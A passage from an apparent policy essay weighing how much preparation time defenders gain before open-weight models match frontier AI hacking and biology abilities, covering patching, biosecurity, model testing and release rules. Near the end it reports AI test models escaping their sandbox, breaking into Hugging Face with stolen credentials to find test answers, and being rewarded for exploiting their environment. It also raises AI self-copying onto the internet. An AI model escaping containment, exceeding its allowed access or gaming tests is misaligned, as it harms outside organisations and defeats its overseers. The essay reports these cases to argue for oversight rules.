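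At that pace, four months would bring in about 110 million masks and a year about 330 million, less than a tenth of the estimated need. The government was buying when every country wanted the same goods. A calmer market would probably help, but factories can't fill an order for billions of masks at once. Unlike a software fix, a mask stockpile also needs money every year, because masks expire and used ones have to be replaced. When COVID-19 arrived, the United States had not fully replaced the masks it used in the 2009 flu pandemic.

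The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started its national programme for finding viruses in sewage in September 2020 and added the results to its public COVID-19 data 17 months later, in February 2022. Once sampling sites and laboratories are in place, adding a test for another known virus is much quicker. But most such tests detect only particular genetic sequences, so they would miss an unfamiliar pathogen. Reading all the genetic material in a sample can reveal one, at a higher cost.

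Governments can start work on the sites, laboratories and data systems without waiting for a specific threat. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Harvard, treats COVID-19 as a stress test that exposed failures in existing monitoring, and calls for systems built for continuous readiness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) goes further and calls the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat. If that is right, extra months will help only if someone uses them to change the system.

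### Testing models as defensive work

Defenders can't prepare for an ability that nobody has measured. Testing the first model with a new ability also lets them forecast what later models will be able to do. A software maker that used Mythos Preview's results in April 2026 to forecast what open-weight models could do by the autumn would have planned correctly.

Testing also takes time. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the weights, and published the results on 17 July, 31 days after the release. It published its assessment of GLM-5.3 roughly 20 days after the weights came out. CAISI and the UK institute produced a preliminary hacking assessment of Kimi K3 within about two weeks of the model's announcement.

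CAISI could work this quickly partly because the tests already existed. Eight of the nine capability benchmarks in its assessment of GLM-5.2 were public, and CAISI had built the ninth itself. It still had to run the model on its own servers and reproduce some of Z.ai's results to rule out set-up errors.

#### Tests before release

Tests before a release are more useful for lengthening the buffer, but testers often get little time. When the British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, they called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with some later OpenAI models. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that testers discovered some dangerous abilities only two months into testing.

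If a hard-to-find ability typically takes two months to discover, a test of a few days would usually miss it. Defenders would then learn of it from outside researchers or from an attack. If a rule requires testing but sets no minimum time or access for testers, they could report no problems and give defenders no warning.

#### Building a new test

Running an existing test takes weeks, but building a new one can take longer than the buffer. A question-and-answer test of biology is fairly quick to write. Testing whether a model helps a novice in a real laboratory is much harder, because this takes people, equipment and weeks of supervised work.

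From June to August 2025, the research group Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks modelled on the steps of making a virus. Some could use AI models and the others only the internet. About 5% of those with AI and 7% of those with only the internet completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group published the results in February 2026, eight months after the trial began. If open-weight models trailed the leading ones by the usual three to ten months, they might already have matched the models in the trial by then.

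The time left for defenders is

$$U = L - T_{\text{build}} - T_{\text{run}}$$

where L is the follower lag, T_build is the time it takes to build the test after the model appears, and T_run is the time to run it and publish the result. With a lag of five months and a finished test that takes one month to run and publish, defenders have four months. If testers first need three months to build it, defenders have one. For a laboratory trial like Active Site's, which takes eight months from first session to publication, U is negative.

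The formula assumes that defenders learn nothing until the test is published. They could learn sooner if the developer warned them early or if testers shared interim results in confidence. The simplest way to save time is to build the test before the model exists. Governments can do this because they already know which abilities worry them, such as giving practical help with known pathogens.

#### Weak tests

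Even a prompt test can waste the buffer if its result is wrong. If a government misjudged the first model to reach an ability, as Japan's AI Safety Institute at first misjudged GLM-5.3, defenders might wait months before starting work.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 probably understate what an attacker could get from it, because CAISI left the model's trained refusals on when measuring ability. CAISI also didn't check whether the model's answers to the biology questions were right, so a health department couldn't tell from the result whether to hurry its preparations.

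A false alarm also does harm. Hospitals and laboratories that spend a winter preparing for an ability the model doesn't have will take the next warning less seriously.

A single American agency, NIST, has to do much of this work. It includes CAISI, and must now also write the DNA screening standards, verify the screening tools and test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. NIST's duties under the new policy depend on available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University thinks it has a great deal to do in a short time. Laboratories will also depend on a public list of approved suppliers, which the health department has to maintain, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* by CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance. Delays at NIST could therefore hold up both the screening of DNA orders and the testing of AI models.

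### Institutions that adapt slowly

Sometimes the defence requires people to change how they work, not to invent or build anything. Schools are a well-documented case. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. New York City's schools blocked it on their networks in January 2023 and lifted the block that May. In September 2026, almost four years after the release, Education Week reported that the two largest American school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, were announcing bans on student use of generative AI.

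Schools moved slowly partly because they disagree about what they are trying to achieve. A utility installing a patch has a clear goal, while a teacher may want students to use AI in one lesson and not in the next. The product also kept changing, so a policy written for the chatbot of 2023 didn't fit the tools of 2026. And schools had no deadline, whereas a sudden rise in attacks would probably make a hospital move faster. Four years is therefore better read as a warning about tasks with disputed goals than as a forecast for all institutions.

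Fraud with imitated voices is closer to the threats that regulators worry about. In 2019 criminals used software that copied a chief executive's voice to defraud a British energy company of about €220,000. In January 2024 an automated call imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. Eighteen days later, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls already covered AI-generated voices.

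The commission could act that fast because it had a suitable law and didn't need anyone else's agreement. But its ruling came almost five years after the theft from the energy company, and it let officials punish callers but didn't help people answering the phone recognise a fake. In the same month as the New Hampshire call, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with imitations of his colleagues.

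A company can prevent that kind of theft with a simple rule, such as calling back on a known number before making a large payment, and could introduce it in a week. But millions of companies and families would each have to do so, and most don't learn they need to until someone they know has lost money. The last stage of software repair has the same difficulty.

### What fits into a buffer

The durations below are measured from the start of the work, and they are rough because many rest on a single case. Vaccine development is timed from when scientists have the virus's sequence, so a buffer before the attack doesn't shorten it. The software rows use 2025 patching times.

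| Task | Typical duration | 4 months | 7 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update browsers and centrally managed office computers | Days to two weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run existing tests on a new model and publish the results | Three to five weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give the first volunteer a vaccine against a new virus | About two months (COVID-19) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patch about 80% of affected company machines | Three months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
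| Patch half of affected network equipment | Over seven and a half months | No | No | Yes |
| Run and publish a laboratory trial of AI help for novices | Eight months, plus preparation | No | No | Perhaps |
| Authorise a vaccine against a new virus | About 11 months (COVID-19); the goal is 100 days | Only if the goal is met | Only if the goal is met | Yes |
| Bring an issued US screening policy fully into force | About 11 months | No | No | Barely |
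| Adopt the EU's screening law after its proposal | 13 to 24 months, if adopted in 2027 | No | No | No |
| Set up national sewage monitoring with public results | 17 months | No | No | No |
| Replace the US screening policy after the president's order | 18 months | No | No | No |
| Buy 500 million masks | 18 months (planned) | No | No | No |
| Settle school policy on chatbots | Almost four years, and unfinished | No | No | No |

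## When an extra month is worth having

Defensive work can take days or years, so adding a month to an adaptation buffer can be worth a great deal or nothing. The month's value is the expected harm prevented by the work people finish in it, minus what people lose because of the delay.

### Putting a value on a month

Suppose attackers get a capability B months after defenders learn of it, and a regulator counts the harm over the next N months. Let D be the harm attackers would do in a month if every vulnerable system were exposed, e_k the average share of systems still exposed in month k, and C the cost of the delay. If the buffer lasts one month longer, attackers lose month B+1, when many systems are exposed, and gain a month at the end, when fewer are. The extra month is therefore worth

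$$V = D\,(e_{B+1} - e_{B+N+1}) - C$$

With a five-month buffer and six months of attacks, this means comparing the sixth month with the twelfth.

| Systems | Exposed in month 6 | Exposed in month 12 | Harm avoided, before subtracting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers that update themselves | about 0% | about 0% | almost none |
| Typical company machines (Qualys's 2025 figures) | 14% | 9% | 5% of D |
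| Network equipment, if half is fixed every 7.6 months | 61% | 35% | 26% of D |
| Machines nobody updates | 100% | 100% | none |

An extra month helps most when defenders are slow but still working. It does little for those who have finished and nothing for those who never start. The 26% is probably too high, because patching usually slows over time. Nobody has measured D for any of these groups. The formula also leaves out the benefit to victims of being attacked a month later, which they would get even if no one used the time.

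*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) weighs the damage a delay prevents against what the developer loses by waiting, using a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer gives its new model to the defender at once and to the attacker after a window it chooses. Each week, the defender and attacker both try to advance one step on up to three software flaws. One unit of damage is what an attacker does in a week with an unpatched flaw, and the developer loses 0.05 units for each week of waiting. For Mythos Preview and two flaws, the best window in the game is 24 weeks, or 168 days, which is 25 days longer than the buffer defenders actually had. It avoids about 3.5 units of damage, while the developer loses 1.2 units by waiting.

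The 168-day figure is a poor guide to policy. With one flaw instead of two, the best window is 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues also picked their delay cost from the range in which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. Their finding that some head start is better than none is more reliable, since it held in 80% to 95% of cases when they varied the models' abilities at random.

### Repairs that last and repairs that wear off

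Once a developer removes a flaw, attackers can't use it against anyone who has installed the fix. A filter that recognises a known attack works only until attackers change the attack. Suppose each prevents $1 million of harm a month at first. Over three years, removing the flaw saves $36 million. If the filter loses half its effect every two months, it saves about $2.9 million, so a month spent removing the flaw is worth about twelve times as much as a month spent on the filter.

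The case of cURL, a data-transfer tool, suggests that removing flaws has a cumulative effect. cURL is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that Mythos Preview then found just one minor flaw in it. Either the earlier work had left little to find, or the remaining flaws are beyond current models. The second possibility is less comforting because a later model might find them.

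Most software still has many flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations with weak security, observes that there are more vulnerabilities than attackers have the capacity to exploit. An attacker who loses one way into a hospital may therefore use another, and fixing a hundred flaws out of thousands may prevent very little harm. The paper also cites the researcher Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to produce more products to defend, and more complex ones, though it may also help people design safer systems.

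So an extra month of repairs is worth most for programs like cURL, where few flaws are left, and for programs that attackers can't easily avoid, such as a popular browser. Where attackers keep adapting, defenders benefit more from staff and routines that let them respond every week than from any single filter they finish in that time.

### Newer models against older ones

By the time a follower catches up, the first developer usually has a better model. If defenders can use it to stop attacks made with older models, the buffer never really ends, and an extra month matters less. Toner discusses this argument in a footnote, with the example of GPT-6-level defence against GPT-5-level hacking. She thinks this approach can work to some extent in some cases, but only as one part of using the buffer well.

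The speeds in Landolt and colleagues' game show how such an advantage would work. If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average, so a series of steps takes

$$T = \sum_i \frac{1}{\kappa_i}$$

With Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about 7 weeks to find a flaw and build an exploit. A defender with the same model needs about 10 weeks to find the flaw, write a fix, test it and ship it. The attacker finishes first because the defender has more steps, even though the defender is at least as fast at each one. An attacker with only the older Opus 4.6 needs almost 12 weeks, so the defender ships first. But users need about another nine weeks to install the fix, and only about a sixth of them would have it when the exploit was ready.

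Attackers in this game are probably slower than real ones. Landolt and colleagues got the probabilities by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts, and this simulated panel gave Mythos Preview a 29% chance per week of turning a published fix into an exploit. In Anthropic's own test, the model did that for eight of 18 Firefox fixes in about 12 hours. If attackers with older models are also much faster than the panel assumed, defenders' newer models may not be enough.

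Direct contests are less discouraging for defenders. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) had AI agents attack and defend systems against live opponents. Defenders often found and blocked weak points before attackers could finish a long chain of steps, but doing so sometimes interrupted the service. When the researchers counted only defences that kept the service running, they found no significant difference between defenders' success and attackers' success at getting in. The contests lasted 15 minutes, which is too short for a patient attacker to wear a defender down.

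Organisations must also be willing to use the newer model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that there are no standard ways to check the quality of AI tools, which makes it hard to adopt them where reliability is essential. A power company can't use a tool that fails nine times out of ten, though an attacker can. Toner worries that the security practices of critical infrastructure may prove extremely difficult to overhaul, and that new techniques could suddenly make models that have already spread much better at hacking.

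The same disagreement appears in forecasts of much stronger AI. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises forecasters for ignoring open models. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario AI 2027, replied that open models a year behind would matter little once superintelligent systems were working for governments, because those systems would catch most terrorists and limit the damage from the rest, though he said he was not confident in this. The post's author objected that AI might help someone make a dangerous virus well before any superintelligence existed to stop them. If so, newer models would give no protection in the years when preparation matters most.

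### Several threats at once

A second dangerous capability may appear before defenders have finished preparing for the first. If a new one arrives every A months and preparing for each takes P months, defenders will be preparing for an average of P/A capabilities at once. With A = 5 and P = 12, that is 2.4. After the first ten months, they would always be preparing for two or three at once.

If the same people have to do all the work one job after another, they fall further behind. Every five months brings another 12 months of work, and they finish only five months' worth. A rule that lengthens each buffer by a month doesn't help much, because new capabilities still arrive every five months. The extra month delays the start, but the backlog then grows at the same rate.

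The backlog shrinks if some of the work done against one threat also helps against the next. Suppose that listing equipment, hiring staff and speeding up updates take eight of the 12 months and don't need repeating. Each later effort then takes only four months, and defenders can keep up. This reusable work is therefore the best use of an early buffer, even if it does less against the first threat than a more specialised defence.

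The interval may be getting shorter. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that the UK government thinks AI hacking ability is doubling every four months, rather than every eight as before. Faster doubling also gives defenders with the newest models a bigger advantage. A follower five months behind would trail by a factor of about 1.5 if ability doubled every eight months, and 2.4 if it doubled every four. Faster progress therefore favours defenders who can adopt each new model quickly and harms those who need a year to act.

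Clymer and colleagues call it *adaptation lag* when safety and governance measures fall behind fast-changing abilities. They expect it to get worse if AI systems start doing much of the research on new AI systems. Toner is pessimistic about a world that faces several new threats, economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil within a few years.

### Harm from the first model

In July 2026, two OpenAI models being tested inside the company broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Z.ai, Moonshot and the other followers were not involved, so a longer delay before they caught up would not have helped Hugging Face.

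According to OpenAI (2026), the company was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of exploit-building tasks. To see their full hacking ability, it ran them with fewer refusals than usual and without the filters it puts on its products. The test environment had no direct internet access, but it could fetch software packages through an intermediary program. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to move through OpenAI's research systems until they reached a machine with an internet connection. They then worked out that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions, and combined stolen passwords with other previously unknown flaws to run code on its servers.

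One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* later identified this model as the main cause. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder stole credentials and reached some internal datasets, but that the company found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

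OpenAI had earlier warnings. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that one of its teams saw models reaching the open internet from the test environment in late May, and that testing continued after an alert in June. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environment. After the break-in, Anthropic also reviewed its own hacking tests and found three cases since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, according to Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute.

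Delaying a product's release would not have helped here, because the most dangerous model was never going to be a product. A rule could require developers to isolate hacking tests properly, monitor them, and stop them if a model escapes. It could also require developers to report escapes. According to The Next Web, Europe's existing incident-reporting rules may not cover the research model that did most of the work.

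These duties would be useful even if followers caught up the next day, because they reduce harm that the first developer would cause. The same is true of rules against losing control of AI systems, a danger that Toner deliberately leaves out of her argument for buffers. Clymer and colleagues fear that AI agents could copy their own software onto the internet and continue improving there. If that happened, better-prepared defenders might not be able to fix it later. Clymer and colleagues want developers to detect AI agents misusing their computers, and to protect their software from theft by both outsiders and their own AI systems.

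Even so, a rule on the first developer protects people from only one source of this danger. A follower that runs the same kind of test five months later without the precautions could cause the same accident. The rule then prevents the first break-in, but prevents the second only if the follower has learned from the leader's precautions. That is a good reason to make the rule and to extend it to followers that a government can reach.

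### What holding back costs

The cost C includes more than a developer's lost sales. In the Lawfare article *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) support giving defenders first access to dangerous models but list its drawbacks. Useful and even lifesaving applications arrive later. Outsiders can't check what a developer says about a model they can't use. And restricted access divides organisations into those that have the best AI and those that don't.

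The companies disadvantaged by that division object most strongly. Baptista and Chen report that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it argued that developers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. Saxe adds in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that strict release rules make it harder for startups and independent researchers to build new defences. Z.ai sells a competing model, but Saxe's point doesn't depend on who makes it.

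#### Hugging Face's defence

The break-in gave open-model advocates their best example. Hugging Face first sent more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder to leading closed models for analysis. The requests contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked them because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which kept the stolen credentials inside the company, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. The software developer Simon Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms security.

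Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, and Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. If a rule on American companies had slowed Z.ai by a month, GLM-5.2 would have come out on the day of the announcement, too late for Hugging Face to use in its investigation. Hugging Face would probably have had to use an older open model, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro.

But the example supports openness less than it seems. Safeguards on models already on sale caused the problem, and releasing new models sooner would not have changed those safeguards. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders, and doing so earlier might have solved the problem without open weights. Commey suggests an emergency mode that providers could switch on for responders they have already identified. He also notes that nobody compared GLM-5.2 with other models on the same logs, so its contribution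 is unknown. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

The lack of refusals that helped Hugging Face also helps criminals. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the test.

#### Who adapts faster

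The main reply to open-model advocates is Papadatos's point that ransomware gangs adapt faster than hospitals. If he is right, equal access helps the gangs more. Similarly, in Commey's simulations, under his baseline assumptions, releasing a model to everyone at once works better than giving defenders a head start only if ordinary defenders put it to use sooner than skilled attackers do. Hugging Face could do that with its own engineers and servers, but few hospitals could.

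The condition is hard to check in general. Commey also compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards did best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, closed access in 18%, and open weights with few restrictions in 7%. When he allowed more extreme assumptions, the share for closed access rose to 32%. These shares, which are not probabilities, show how much the answer depends on quantities that nobody has measured, such as how long a small defender takes to turn access into working protection.

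Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to shorten that time. They argue that most hospitals and utilities can't use a powerful model directly, because they first need tools that fit their systems and staff who can supervise them. They propose deciding which organisations need help most urgently, building and testing tools for them, and sending engineers to install the tools. The US health research agency ARPA-H is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. In the formula for V, work like this moves hospitals from the row for machines nobody updates to one where an extra month has some value.

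They compare a buffer without such work to China's experience with COVID-19. Strict lockdowns kept the virus out for two years, but vaccination among vulnerable older people stayed low, and a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended.

### Whether the month would have come anyway

A sceptic can accept all of this and still see little point in a rule. Followers trailed by four to seven months in hacking before any law required a delay, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview voluntarily. A rule might add only a few weeks. Most defenders don't use the time they already have, since organisations took longer to patch known flaws in 2025 than in the year before. Aspen Digital argues that the bottleneck is now checking flaws, fixing them and installing the fixes, rather than finding them. Restricting models speeds up none of these steps. If the exposed share barely falls from month to month,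 V is close to −C, and the rule does more harm than good.

This argument is strongest against rules that delay releases and weaker against a duty to tell defenders what a model can do, because the time before followers catch up helps only people who know the capability exists. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. A company planning by that trend would have expected this level of ability in about November 2026, more than two months after anyone could download GLM-5.3. Nearly all of its time to prepare came from Anthropic's announcement in April.

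Anthropic chose to make that announcement, but developers don't always do so. OpenAI had a research model that was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the public learned of the model's part in the break-in only on 21 July, after it had attacked another company. If OpenAI had been required to report in late May that its models were escaping their test environment, Hugging Face could have had about six weeks' warning, though it might not have acted on it. But a report costs far less than a delayed product, so C is small, and the warning would be worth having even if only a few companies acted on it.
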